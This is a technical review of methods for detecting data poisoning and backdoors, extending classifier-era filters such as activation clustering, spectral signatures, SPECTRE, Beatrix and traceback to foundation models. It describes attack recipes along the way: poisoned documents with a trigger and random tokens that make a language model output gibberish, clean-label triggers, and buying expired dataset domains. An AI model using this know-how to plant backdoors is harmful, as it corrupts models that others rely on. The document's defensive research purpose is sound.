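# Detecting poisoned inputs in pre-trained foundation models

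## What poisoning is and what a detector can inspect

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model learns a behaviour its developer never intended. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which ordinary accuracy tests reveal. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase, a writing style, a topic or a small patch on an image. Without the trigger the model works normally, so tests on normal inputs don't reveal the backdoor. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017.

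Most methods for finding such poison were designed for image classifiers. Much of today's AI is instead built on foundation models, which differ from classifiers in ways that affect detection.

### Classifiers and foundation models

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. If the list has *m* labels, the network computes *m* probabilities for an image and returns the most probable label. Developers train it on correctly labeled examples, and the datasets are small by current standards. Much of the research on poisoning uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes.

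A foundation model is a large model that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The pretraining is self-supervised, so it needs no human labels. The model learns, for example, by matching images to their captions or by predicting the next word. An image encoder returns an embedding, the vector by which the model represents the image internally, and a language model returns text of any length on any subject, so neither picks its output from a fixed list of answers.

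Developers also don't curate the training data as they did for traditional models. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, and developers scrape text on that scale from wherever they can find it. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of such a model into pretraining, fine-tuning and inference, whereas a traditional model had only training and use. Different organisations often handle the different stages, so the people who rely on a model may never have seen what went into it. In practice, the boundary between traditional and pretrained models blurs. For example, a small classifier trained on top of a pretrained image encoder has a fixed list of labels, like a traditional model, but also relies on whatever the encoder learned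 from the web.

### A backdoor in images and a backdoor in text

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard image example in *BadNets*. They used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They took training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". The network they trained on both clean and altered photographs averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean photographs, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered ones. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

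In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models from scratch on data that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, then a trigger string, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A few hundred of these documents are enough to make a model produce gibberish when a prompt contains the trigger, while it still writes fluently otherwise. They appended the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the increase in perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. They counted an increase above 50 as a success, and successful attacks produced increases above 200.

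The second attack changes no label, because the data has none. The "wrong answer" is simply the text that follows the trigger.

Where labels exist, it matters whether the attacker changes them. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines the two cases formally. Take a training set of *N* samples, each a pair (*x*, *y*) of an input and its label. The attacker picks *M* of them, which makes the poison rate *M*/*N*, and inserts a trigger *t* into each, turning *x* into φ(*x*, *t*). In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also replaces *y* with a label of their choice. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves *y* unchanged, and every poisoned sample still looks correctly labelled to a person who checks it. The stop signs are dirty-label, so anyone who looks at the photograph can see that the label is wrong.

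*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) gives text examples of dirty-label and clean-label poisoning, with "James Bond" as the trigger and sentiment analysis as the task. One dirty-label sample is a complaint about something "without much energy or tension", paired with an incorrect label. A clean-label sample contains a greeting to James Bond and has the correct label. The clean-label attack works because the model learns to associate the trigger with a label when the two repeatedly appear together.

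In the experiments of *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), clean-label poisoning needed at least 25 times as many samples as dirty-label poisoning for a comparable or lower success rate. But a detector that looks for mismatches between content and label will find nothing in a clean-label attack. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority tested only against dirty-label attacks. Over 73% used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

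### Where poison gets in and what the defender holds

Pretraining data is the part of training most exposed to attackers. An attacker can edit public web pages or exploit datasets that are only lists of web addresses. NIST describes how someone might buy domains on such a list and replace their contents. The defender is the model's developer, who holds the entire corpus and the training code but no labels. Many detection methods also assume a small reserve of samples known to be clean. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a study of detection across several styles of training, allowed each defender 1,000 such images. A developer can probably find that many, but NIST warns that detecting poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult".

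After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, such as instructions paired with good answers. Language models usually go through instruction tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers are used to adjust the model. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out that the data for every stage comes partly from untrusted sources, either the internet or crowdworkers. A defender at this stage has the pretrained model and a dataset of manageable size, usually with labels or model answers. This is the foundation-model setting most similar to the classifier setting. It is less clear how easily an attacker could get poisoned examples into such a dataset in practice, and Souly and colleagues note that researchers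 have studied this less than poisoning through the public web.

The remaining route is through downloaded weights. An attacker trains or alters a model and uploads it to a public repository. With direct access to the weights, the attacker may not need poisoned data. Further training by the person who downloads the model does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign network and retrained its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. This effect was weaker than in the original attack, but a network trained without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points on the same triggered signs.

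Someone who downloads a model gets very little besides the model itself. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concentrated on inspecting finished models and left the search for poisoned data largely outside its scope. TrojAI's detectors could read the weights, but *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes a defender who can only type inputs and read outputs, with no training data, no original weights for comparison and no idea what the trigger might be.

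Indirect prompt injection, NIST's term for malicious instructions in a document that a model retrieves while it works, is a different problem because it does not require the model's training to have been poisoned.

### What a detector can look at

A detector can examine only what the defender has access to. A defender who has the training set can use sample filtering, in which the detector gives every sample a suspicion score and the defender removes those above some threshold before training the final model. According to Pan and colleagues, most filters first need a model trained on the suspect data. They then compare how that model handles each sample, using its outputs, its internal activations or its gradients (the direction in which the sample pushes the weights). Training this first model is cheap on CIFAR-10, but Anwar and colleagues put the cost of training the smallest Llama 2 language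 model at roughly $300,000, and the largest at more than $2.5 million.

Run-time detection inspects each input while the model is in service and decides whether to allow or block it. Because someone is waiting for an answer, methods that need minutes per input are of little use. Run-time detection leaves the backdoor in place and gives no warning until an attacker uses the trigger.

A defender who has no training data to examine can still inspect the model itself. The detector then gives a result for the whole model, often the probability that it contains a backdoor, and the defender needs this result only once, before deployment. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis checks the model's parameters for statistical anomalies without running any inputs. Trigger recovery, which they call trigger inversion, works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input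 that activates the suspected backdoor, so a successful search also produces a candidate trigger. Neither approach identifies the training samples that caused the backdoor.

### Measuring a detector

A worked example from Pan and colleagues shows how the usual measures fit together. They poisoned 2,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with a visible patch and ran a well-known filter over the whole set. Their published rates imply these counts:

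| | Flagged by the filter | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 2,391 | 109 | 2,500 |
| Clean images | 1,359 | 46,141 | 47,500 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, here 2,391 of 2,500, or 95.6%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean items that it flags, here 1,359 of 47,500, or 2.9%. Despite the high detection rate and low false alarm rate, more than a third of the flagged images were clean, because clean images outnumbered poisoned ones by 19 to 1.

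That imbalance becomes severe at web scale. In a corpus of 100 million clean documents and 250 poisoned ones, a filter with the same two rates would catch about 239 of the poisoned documents but also flag about 2.9 million clean ones.

Both rates depend on where the defender sets the threshold. A lower threshold catches more poison but raises more false alarms. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned item above a random clean one, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. AUC is convenient for comparing methods, but it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. When poison is very rare, a detector can have a high AUC and still raise too many false alarms to be practical. The same measures apply to live inputs and whole models, which take the place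 of training samples in the table.

The attack success rate measures the poisoned model rather than the detector. It is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Researchers can calculate it for a classifier by counting labels, but for a language model they first have to define success. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues counted how often a triggered model switched from English to German. In another, where the attack was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, they used a second language model to judge whether it had complied.

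This measure matters for filters because one with a good detection rate can still leave a working backdoor behind. Pan and colleagues removed everything a filter flagged and trained a new model on the rest. The 109 poisoned images the filter missed let the attack succeed 48.4% of the time, down from 96.5% without filtering. In their experiments, the attack still succeeded more than 30% of the time when more than 30 poisoned images remained. Retraining also shows the harm from false alarms. Another filter in the same comparison caught 90.5% of the poison but discarded 40.1% of the clean images. The retrained model's accuracy on clean inputs fell from 93.4% to 76.9%, and the attack still worked 81.3% of the time. A fair test of a filter therefore involves retraining on the data it keeps and trying the trigger again. This is inexpensive for a classifier, but for a foundation model it means paying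 for pretraining twice, which few people can afford.

### The question for foundation models

Detectors for classifiers rely on several conditions that make detection easier. Every training sample has a label, so a filter can compare a suspect image with others of its class. There are only *m* possible wrong answers, so a search for a trigger can try them one at a time. Training a spare model takes little compute. In most of the work that NIST reviews, the trigger is a fixed pattern.

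Foundation models remove or weaken each of these. Reese and colleagues found that techniques built for images often failed on language, and that adapting them took their teams significant work. They call traditional detection methods "obsolete" for large language models, because there are too many possible text inputs to search and because a trigger can now be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Anwar and colleagues make the same point about the size of the input space, more cautiously. This is a strong argument against searching a model for an unknown trigger, but a much weaker one against a filter that already has the poisoned sample or a run-time detector that receives the triggered input. Which assumptions of the classifier detectors still hold when there are no labels and the outputs are sentences may well depend on what is being inspected.

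## How detectors for classifiers find poisoned training samples

A backdoored classifier gives a stop sign with a yellow sticker the same label as an ordinary speed-limit sign. It responds to the features of speed-limit signs in the ordinary sign, but to the features of a stop sign plus the sticker in the altered one. Just before its final layer, the network still represents the two images by different vectors. A defender can therefore train a network on the suspect data, read out those vectors and search for samples whose vectors are separated from those of the rest of their class.

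The filters in this family differ mainly in how they measure the separation between poisoned and clean samples. Almost all of them sort the training set by label and search one class at a time, and their success depends on this step more than it seems to.

### Splitting each class into two clusters

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a filter that needs no trusted data. It has four steps:

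1. Train a network on the untrusted dataset.
2. Run every training sample through the network and record the activations (the numerical outputs) of the last hidden layer.
3. Group these vectors by class and compress each one to about ten numbers, because distances become less informative in very high dimensions.
4. Split each class in two with *k*-means, an algorithm that places points in groups so that each point is close to its group's centre.

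*k*-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender has to decide whether either is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. The most reliable was to retrain the network without one cluster and then classify the samples left out. Let *l* be the number of these samples that the new network assigns to their given label, and *p* the number that it assigns to the most common other class. The network should assign most clean samples to their given label, but it should classify stop signs labelled "speed limit" as stop signs. The filter flags the cluster as poisoned if *l*/*p* is below 1. In the experiments, *l*/*p* was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

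The other two tests avoid retraining. One compares cluster sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, though sometimes 70/30, while poisoned classes split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. The second uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was less dependable, with scores of 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones.

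On MNIST, with 10% of the data poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with an F1 score of 99.96%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels gave an F1 score of only 15.8%, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. On traffic signs, the F1 score was 100% at poison rates of both 15% and 33%.

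Detection accuracy was also 100% on a small text dataset. Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews, labelled them negative, and made them 10% of the negative class. The smaller cluster's typical words included "good" and "fun", which are odd for negative reviews, so a human checker would recognise the poisoning.

These poison rates are high. Chen and colleagues couldn't implant a working backdoor on the traffic signs at poison rates of 10% or less, so they had no weaker attack to test. Other attacks need much less poison.

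### Scoring samples along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the clusters with a score for each sample. For one class, let R(*x*ᵢ) be the network's representation of sample *x*ᵢ, and let R̄ be the average over the class. Subtract R̄ from every representation and find *v*, the direction along which the results vary most (the top singular vector of the matrix of centred representations). The score is

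τᵢ = ((R(*x*ᵢ) − R̄) · *v*)²

which is the squared distance from the class average along *v*. The defender sets an upper limit ε on the number of poisoned samples, removes the 1.5ε samples with the highest scores from each class, and retrains the network from scratch.

To see why this can work, suppose a class has 95 clean samples and 5 poisoned ones. The clean samples scatter around 0 with variance 1 along every axis, and the trigger puts all five poisoned samples at 10 on one axis. The class average on that axis is 5 × 10 / 100 = 0.5. The clean samples' scatter contributes 0.95 to the variance there, and the gap between the two groups adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75, for a total of about 5.7. Every other axis has a variance of about 1, so *v* points along the poison axis. Each poisoned sample scores (10 − 0.5)², or about 90, while clean samples average about 1, so removing the seven highest-scoring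 samples removes all five poisoned ones.

Tran and colleagues found much the same pattern in real representations. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, using a coloured pixel or a small shape as the trigger. In one case, adding 500 altered images of cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884 and barely changed the next two. In their main results with 500 poisoned images, the filter missed at most seven. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poisoned images. The filter did worst on an attack with 250 poisoned images, of which it missed 57, but the trigger still worked on the retrained network only 2% of the time.

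The algorithm discards many clean images because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With ε = 500, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 7,000 of those 7,500 images are clean. Losing them did little harm on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on normal images stayed between 92% and 93%.

### The same data without labels

Combining two classes like the one in the example and removing their labels gives 200 samples, ten of them poisoned, with five from each class. If the classes are topics, such as sport and cooking, centered at −5 and +5 on a second axis, the variance on this topic axis is 5² + 1 = 26. The variance on the poison axis is still about 5.7.

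The direction of greatest variance is now the topic axis. Poisoned and clean samples both score about 26 on average along it, so the score does not help distinguish them. If the defender removes the 15 samples with the highest scores, on average fewer than one of the ten poisoned samples will be among them.

Activation clustering fails on this data too. *k*-means finds the split that most reduces the variance within clusters. Separating the topics reduces it by 25, while separating the poison reduces it by only 4.75, so the algorithm returns one cluster for sport and one for cooking. Each cluster has 100 samples, and under the cluster-size test an even split suggests a clean class.

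Labels also help by keeping the poison concentrated. The 4.75 in the example depends on poison making up 5% of the class. If 250 poisoned documents sit in a corpus of 100 million, the same gap of 10 adds only 0.00025 to the variance. Almost any natural difference between documents would add more.

Two experiments seem to contradict the example, because their filters worked on classes with obvious natural subgroups. Tran and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's cats and dogs into one class, and their filter still removed every poisoned image from it. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9, poisoned the merged class with images of 4, 5 and 6, and got an F1 score of 99.7%.

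The likely explanation is that the researchers merged the classes before they trained the network. Chen and colleagues suggest that training doesn't require a network to learn differences between samples that share a label, and the 7s, 8s and 9s were poorly separated in their plots. A network trained only to recognise "pets" can represent cats and dogs in much the same way, but a model trained to match images to captions has to represent them differently because captions mention cats and dogs. Self-supervised training should therefore preserve the natural variation that hides the poison in the example, but the merged-class experiments don't test this.

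The method still depends on labels when researchers apply it elsewhere. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) uses spectral signatures on models of code, and its procedure starts by taking each label separately.

### Rescaling the data to expose weak poison

Even when a detector has labels, the poison may not lie along the direction of greatest variance. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on an attack whose poisoned training images have correct labels and no visible trigger. The poisoned class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The filter was applied to the class known to be poisoned, with a threshold that flagged 135 images, but it found no poisoned images for most pairs of source and target classes. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also reports that poisoned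 and clean representations separate poorly when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) measured in *SPECTRE* how the spectral signatures filter fails as poison becomes scarcer. They changed one pixel in pictures of trucks and labelled them "deer". With 500 of these images in the deer class, the filter cut the attack success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate fell only from 89% to 88%. With 125, the rate rose from 63% to 83%, because the samples the filter removed were clean, which gave the remaining poison more influence.

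They found that clean images within one class already varied strongly along some directions, while the poisoned images differed from the clean ones along a direction with little variance. This is the same problem as in the unlabelled example, but within a single class.

SPECTRE rescales the data so that clean samples vary equally in all directions, an operation called whitening. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the clean samples, each representation *h*ᵢ becomes

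*z*ᵢ = Σ^(−1/2) (*h*ᵢ − μ)

In the example with two topics, whitening shrinks the clean variance on the topic axis from 26 to 1 and leaves the clean variance on the poison axis at 1. The poison axis then has the greatest variance again, and the poisoned samples stand out.

The defender has to calculate μ and Σ from a mixture of clean and poisoned data. The ordinary covariance matrix of that mixture includes the variance that the poison causes, so dividing by it shrinks the poison too. SPECTRE instead uses robust estimators, which are designed to recover the clean mean and covariance even if a fraction of the samples are corrupt. These estimators need a lot of data. The CIFAR-10 representations have 4,096 dimensions and there are only about 5,000 images per class, so SPECTRE first projects the data onto fewer dimensions, which it selects automatically.

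Its final score is a compromise between two simpler ones. Let S be the covariance matrix of all the whitened samples and I the identity matrix. SPECTRE calculates

τᵢ = *z*ᵢᵀQ*z*ᵢ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

With α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is proportional to the sample's squared length. As α grows, the score depends increasingly on the single direction of greatest variance. Squared length works poorly when the poison differs from clean data along only a few directions, and the single direction works poorly when the poison differs along many. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 throughout.

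SPECTRE kept the attack success rate after retraining to at most 0.4% in all the single-pixel, multi-pixel and wave-pattern attacks tested, with 125 to 500 poisoned images per class. It also worked on clean-label attacks. In one with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed all 125, while activation clustering removed 17 and spectral signatures removed one. The robust estimates contributed a good deal to SPECTRE's performance. In a single-pixel attack with 250 poisoned images, the filter caught 131 without whitening, 203 with the ordinary covariance matrix and 249 with the robust one.

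SPECTRE needs a rough estimate of how many samples are poisoned, because it removes 1.5 times that number. It runs only on the class whose whitened samples have the highest average score. This selected the correct class for every attack with a success rate above 33%, but it assumes that the attacker has a single target class.

Later results were less consistent. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE against an attack on distilled datasets, which are small synthetic replacements for full training sets. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean samples on pictures of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on a third image dataset never exceeded 50%.

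Whitening makes up for missing labels in the two-topic example, provided that the defender can estimate the clean covariance. But suppose the clean data also contains a small natural topic, such as chess problems, that makes up 5% of the corpus and lies at 10 on a third axis. A robust estimator that disregards the most unusual 5% or 10% of samples cannot distinguish the chess problems from poison, and after whitening they score as high as the poison. Web text has many small topics, and this type of filter finds rare and distinctive groups whether or not they are poisoned.

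### Triggers that change from image to image

The filters described so far look for poisoned samples that resemble one another. In a dynamic backdoor, a second network generates a different trigger for each image, and the trigger made for one image usually doesn't work on another. The poisoned representations then mix with the clean ones. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested activation clustering on 43 classes of German traffic signs. Its F1 score for identifying the target class was 92.5% with fixed triggers and 11.1% with dynamic ones.

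Their alternative, Beatrix, examines how features occur together. An intermediate layer of an image network consists of channels, each of which responds to some feature at every position in the image. Write the responses as a matrix *v* with one row per channel. The Gram matrix

G = *vv*ᵀ

has one entry for each pair of channels, and the entry is large if both respond strongly in the same places. Beatrix also calculates higher-order versions, G^(*p*) = (*v*^*p* (*v*^*p*)ᵀ)^(1/*p*), which raise each response to the power *p* and so emphasise the strongest ones. A trigger can disturb these correlations even if it leaves the average representation unchanged.

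Beatrix determines what is normal from a small set of clean images for each class, 30 in most of the experiments. For every entry of the matrices, it computes the median over the clean images and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from that median. The normal range is the median plus or minus 10 MAD. A new image's score is the average amount by which its entries fall outside the ranges for the class that the network assigned to it. The defender sets the threshold from clean images, for instance so that 95% of them pass. Using medians makes the method fairly tolerant of poisoned images in the clean set, and it still worked when up to five of the 30 were poisoned.

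The dynamic-trigger attack on the traffic signs poisoned about 10% of the training images. Beatrix identified the target class with an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for SCAn, an earlier filter that also uses clean samples. Beatrix identified individual images carrying a trigger with an F1 score of 99.8%.

Beatrix is the only one of these methods whose original tests included pretrained image encoders. At a false alarm rate of 1%, Ma and colleagues detected 99.8% of triggered inputs to a backdoored ImageNet encoder and 100% of those to a backdoored version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions. These results are strong, but the encoder's lack of labels mattered little in this test because the attack targeted a particular traffic sign in a later classification task, and the researchers measured deviations within that sign's class. A defender with an unlabelled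 corpus has no such class to compare against.

Beatrix was weaker on text. Ma and colleagues used BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify comments as toxic or non-toxic. At a false alarm rate of 5%, Beatrix detected 89.8% of poisoned inputs when the triggers were lookalike characters, but only 75.2% when the trigger was a different machine-written sentence each time.

### Learning speed, masks and shuffled labels

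Other filters don't depend on where a sample's representation lies. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) uses the order in which a network learns its training samples. The loss on a labelled sample is

ℓᵢ = −log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

which is small once the network gives the correct label a high probability. A trigger that always comes with the same label is an easy pattern to learn, so the loss on poisoned samples should fall first. The defender trains for a short time, sets aside the samples with the lowest loss, and later trains the network to unlearn them. The aim is to get a clean model directly from a poisoned dataset.

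Researchers have disagreed about whether networks learn clean or poisoned samples first. An earlier study found that networks were more accurate on clean samples at the start of training, but *Anti-Backdoor Learning* objects that this study covered only simple attacks like BadNets. An attacker might also choose a trigger that is harder to learn. Clean web documents can be easy to learn too. For example, the loss falls quickly on a licence notice that appears on thousands of pages. If training uses each document only once, the defender also has just one loss value per document and no curve to compare.

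*Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) measures how much of an image the network actually needs. The method, cognitive distillation, looks for a mask *m* with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1 the image stays visible, and where it is 0 random noise δ replaces it:

*x*′ = *m* ⊙ *x* + (1 − *m*) ⊙ δ

Here ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The search minimises the sum of three terms:

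|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| + α‖*m*‖₁ + β TV(*m*)

The first term keeps the network's output on the masked image the same as on the original. The second makes the visible area as small as possible. The third, total variation, penalises ragged masks. For an ordinary picture of a horse, the mask has to keep much of the horse visible. For a poisoned picture, the trigger alone may produce the same output, so an unusually small mask is suspicious.

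The formula doesn't use labels, so *f* could return an embedding instead of class probabilities. This makes cognitive distillation a more natural fit for foundation models than methods that sort by class. Its weakness is that it assumes the trigger needs less of the image than the real content does, which may not be true of a faint pattern spread across the whole picture. Each image also requires its own optimisation, which is feasible for 50,000 small pictures but takes a lot of compute for a web-scale dataset.

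Confusion training, from *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), deliberately makes a network worse at classifying clean samples. The defender assigns random labels to a small reserve of clean samples, too few to train an accurate model, and trains the network on them together with the suspect dataset. The random labels break the connection between ordinary content and the correct class, so the network no longer classifies a picture of a cat as "cat". No sample in the reserve contains the trigger, so the network still associates the trigger with the target class. Samples in the suspect dataset that the network still assigns to their given label are probably poisoned.

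This approach tests directly for a shortcut and doesn't require poisoned samples to cluster. The defender needs labels that can be shuffled and a clean reserve. A poisoned sample in the reserve would weaken the connection that the method relies on.

The filters therefore ask different things of the defender and of the attack:

| Method | Uses class labels | Uses known clean samples | What must be true of the attack |
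|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Yes | No | The poison forms its own cluster, smaller than the clean one |
| Spectral signatures | Yes | No, but needs a limit on the amount of poison | The poison lies along the class's direction of greatest variance |
| SPECTRE | Yes | No, but needs an estimate of the amount of poison | There is one target class, whose clean samples are roughly Gaussian |
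| Beatrix | Yes | About 30 per class | The trigger changes how features occur together |
| Anti-backdoor learning | Yes | No | The network learns the poison before the clean data |
| Cognitive distillation | No | Only to set the threshold | The trigger takes up less of the image than the real content |
| Confusion training | Yes | A small reserve | The trigger predicts the label by itself |

A developer of a foundation model could try to replace the missing labels, for instance by grouping documents by topic and searching each group. Natural variation within a group would have to be smaller than the effect of the poison, and the grouping would have to keep the poisoned samples together. In a classifier, the target label puts them all in one class, but an attacker who spreads one trigger over a hundred topics leaves only a few poisoned samples in each.

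### Working backwards from a failure

A defender who has already seen the backdoor work knows much more than one who hasn't. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from one observed failure, consisting of an input *x*ₐ and the wrong label *y*ₐ that the model gave it. The goal is to find the training samples that caused the failure, so that an investigator can trace them to a data supplier or a breached server.

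Training-data attribution estimates how much each training sample contributed to an output. A common tool is the influence function, which approximates the effect of removing a single sample. Shan and colleagues found that influence functions identified poison on CIFAR-10 with precision and detection rates below 69%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. The researchers argue that the approach is poorly suited to finding poison, because a backdoor needs many poisoned samples and each one alone has little effect.

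They search for guilty groups instead, by repeatedly discarding innocent ones:

1. For each training sample, calculate the gradient that would push the model towards assigning equal probability to every class, as if it had learned nothing from that sample. The gradient, taken over the weights of the final layer, shows how the sample affects the model.
2. Use *k*-means to split the samples into two clusters according to these gradients.
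3. Make the model unlearn one cluster, D₁. Fine-tune it to give equal probabilities on D₁ while keeping its answers on the rest of the data.
4. Check the observed failure again. If F is the original model and F⁻ the model after unlearning, D₁ is innocent when ℓ(F(*x*ₐ), *y*ₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(*x*ₐ), *y*ₐ). This means that the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer without D₁ as it was with it.
5. Discard the innocent cluster, split the remaining samples and repeat until no further division is possible.

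The check in step 4 clearly distinguished poisoned clusters from innocent ones. In a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the loss on the wrong label was 0.09 before unlearning. It fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 when it unlearned a poisoned one.

Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering images and malware detection, with 1,000 observed failures for each. Precision was at least 98.4% and the detection rate at least 96.8%. The dirty-label attacks poisoned 10% of the training data. Clean-label attacks used fewer poisoned samples, and these were closer to clean ones, so the search took longer, with about eleven rounds on CIFAR-10 compared with three for BadNets.

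Traceback's advantage over an ordinary filter was largest for attacks with unusual triggers. One attack used real eyeglasses in photographs of faces as the trigger. Spectral signatures found 67.4% of the poisoned photographs, and fewer than half of the images it flagged were poisoned. Traceback found 97.1%, and 99.5% of the images it flagged were poisoned. The poisoned photographs it missed had hardly contributed to the backdoor. Removing them and retraining lowered the attack success rate by 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 for the same number of poisoned photographs chosen at random.

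Attackers who knew about the method had little success evading it. They could move their poison closer to clean data, but this weakened the backdoor faster than it weakened traceback. In one face-recognition attack, the success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3% while traceback's precision was still 95.9%.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to models that many participants train jointly without sharing their data. The method identifies malicious participants.

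In principle, the check in step 4 also applies to a language model. The prompt replaces *x*ₐ, the harmful answer replaces *y*ₐ, and the model's loss on that answer replaces the classifier's loss on a label. The defender doesn't need to sort by class, because they already know from the observed failure which behaviour to look for.

Computation is a bigger obstacle. Traceback took 142 minutes on one graphics processor for ImageNet's 1.28 million images, and Shan and colleagues report that the time grows in proportion to the number of samples. At that rate, 100 million samples would take nearly eight days for a network of the same size, and large language models are far bigger. The unlearning step is also hard to scale because, while the model unlearns some samples, it is also fine-tuned on the rest of its training data.

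The defender also needs a failure that poisoning caused. Shan and colleagues note that a classifier can make a mistake without poisoning, because it is inaccurate or because someone has manipulated the input, and they mostly leave those cases aside. A language model can give a harmful answer for many reasons unrelated to poisoning, so an investigator would often begin without knowing whether there are any poisoned samples to find.

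## Controlled tests on image encoders and image–text models

The example with two unlabelled topics suggests that filters which search one class at a time will fail once the labels are gone. Pan and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether they do. They evaluated 56 attack settings and compared their own detector, ASSET, with seven earlier ones. The settings covered three ways of training an image model:

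- **Training from scratch.** A classifier learns from labelled images, some of them poisoned.
- **Self-supervised pretraining.** An encoder learns from unlabelled images, some of them poisoned. The developer then trains a final layer on a small, clean, labelled set.
- **Fine-tuning.** The developer takes an encoder already pretrained on ImageNet and trains it further on labelled images, some of them poisoned.

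The seven earlier detectors are activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE, Beatrix, anti-backdoor learning, confusion training and STRIP. STRIP relies on the trigger still working when the rest of the image changes.

Pan and colleagues left confusion training and STRIP out of the self-supervised tests because both require labels, and they adapted the other five methods. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE used representations from the self-supervised encoder. Activation clustering and Beatrix, which normally process each class separately, processed all the images together. Anti-backdoor learning tracked the pretraining loss instead of the classification loss.

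These are the average detection rates on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Detector | From scratch (7 attacks) | Self-supervised (3 attacks) | Fine-tuning (4 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 49 | 18 | 30 |
| Spectral signatures | 52 | 1 | 47 |
| SPECTRE | 68 | 1 | 70 |
| Beatrix | 70 | 26 | 58 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 60 | 11 | 55 |
| STRIP | 40 | – | 55 |
| Confusion training | 84 | – | 64 |
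| ASSET | 96 | 95 | 97 |

The results in the self-supervised column look even worse when false alarms are included. Activation clustering flagged 18% of the poisoned images and 26% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE each flagged about 1% of the poisoned images and nearly 6% of the clean ones. Discarding the same number of images at random would have removed more of the poisoned ones, which is roughly what we would expect from the two-topic example.

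### Comparing the same attacks across regimes

The averages are a poor guide to what the change of regime did, because each column covers different attacks at different poison rates.

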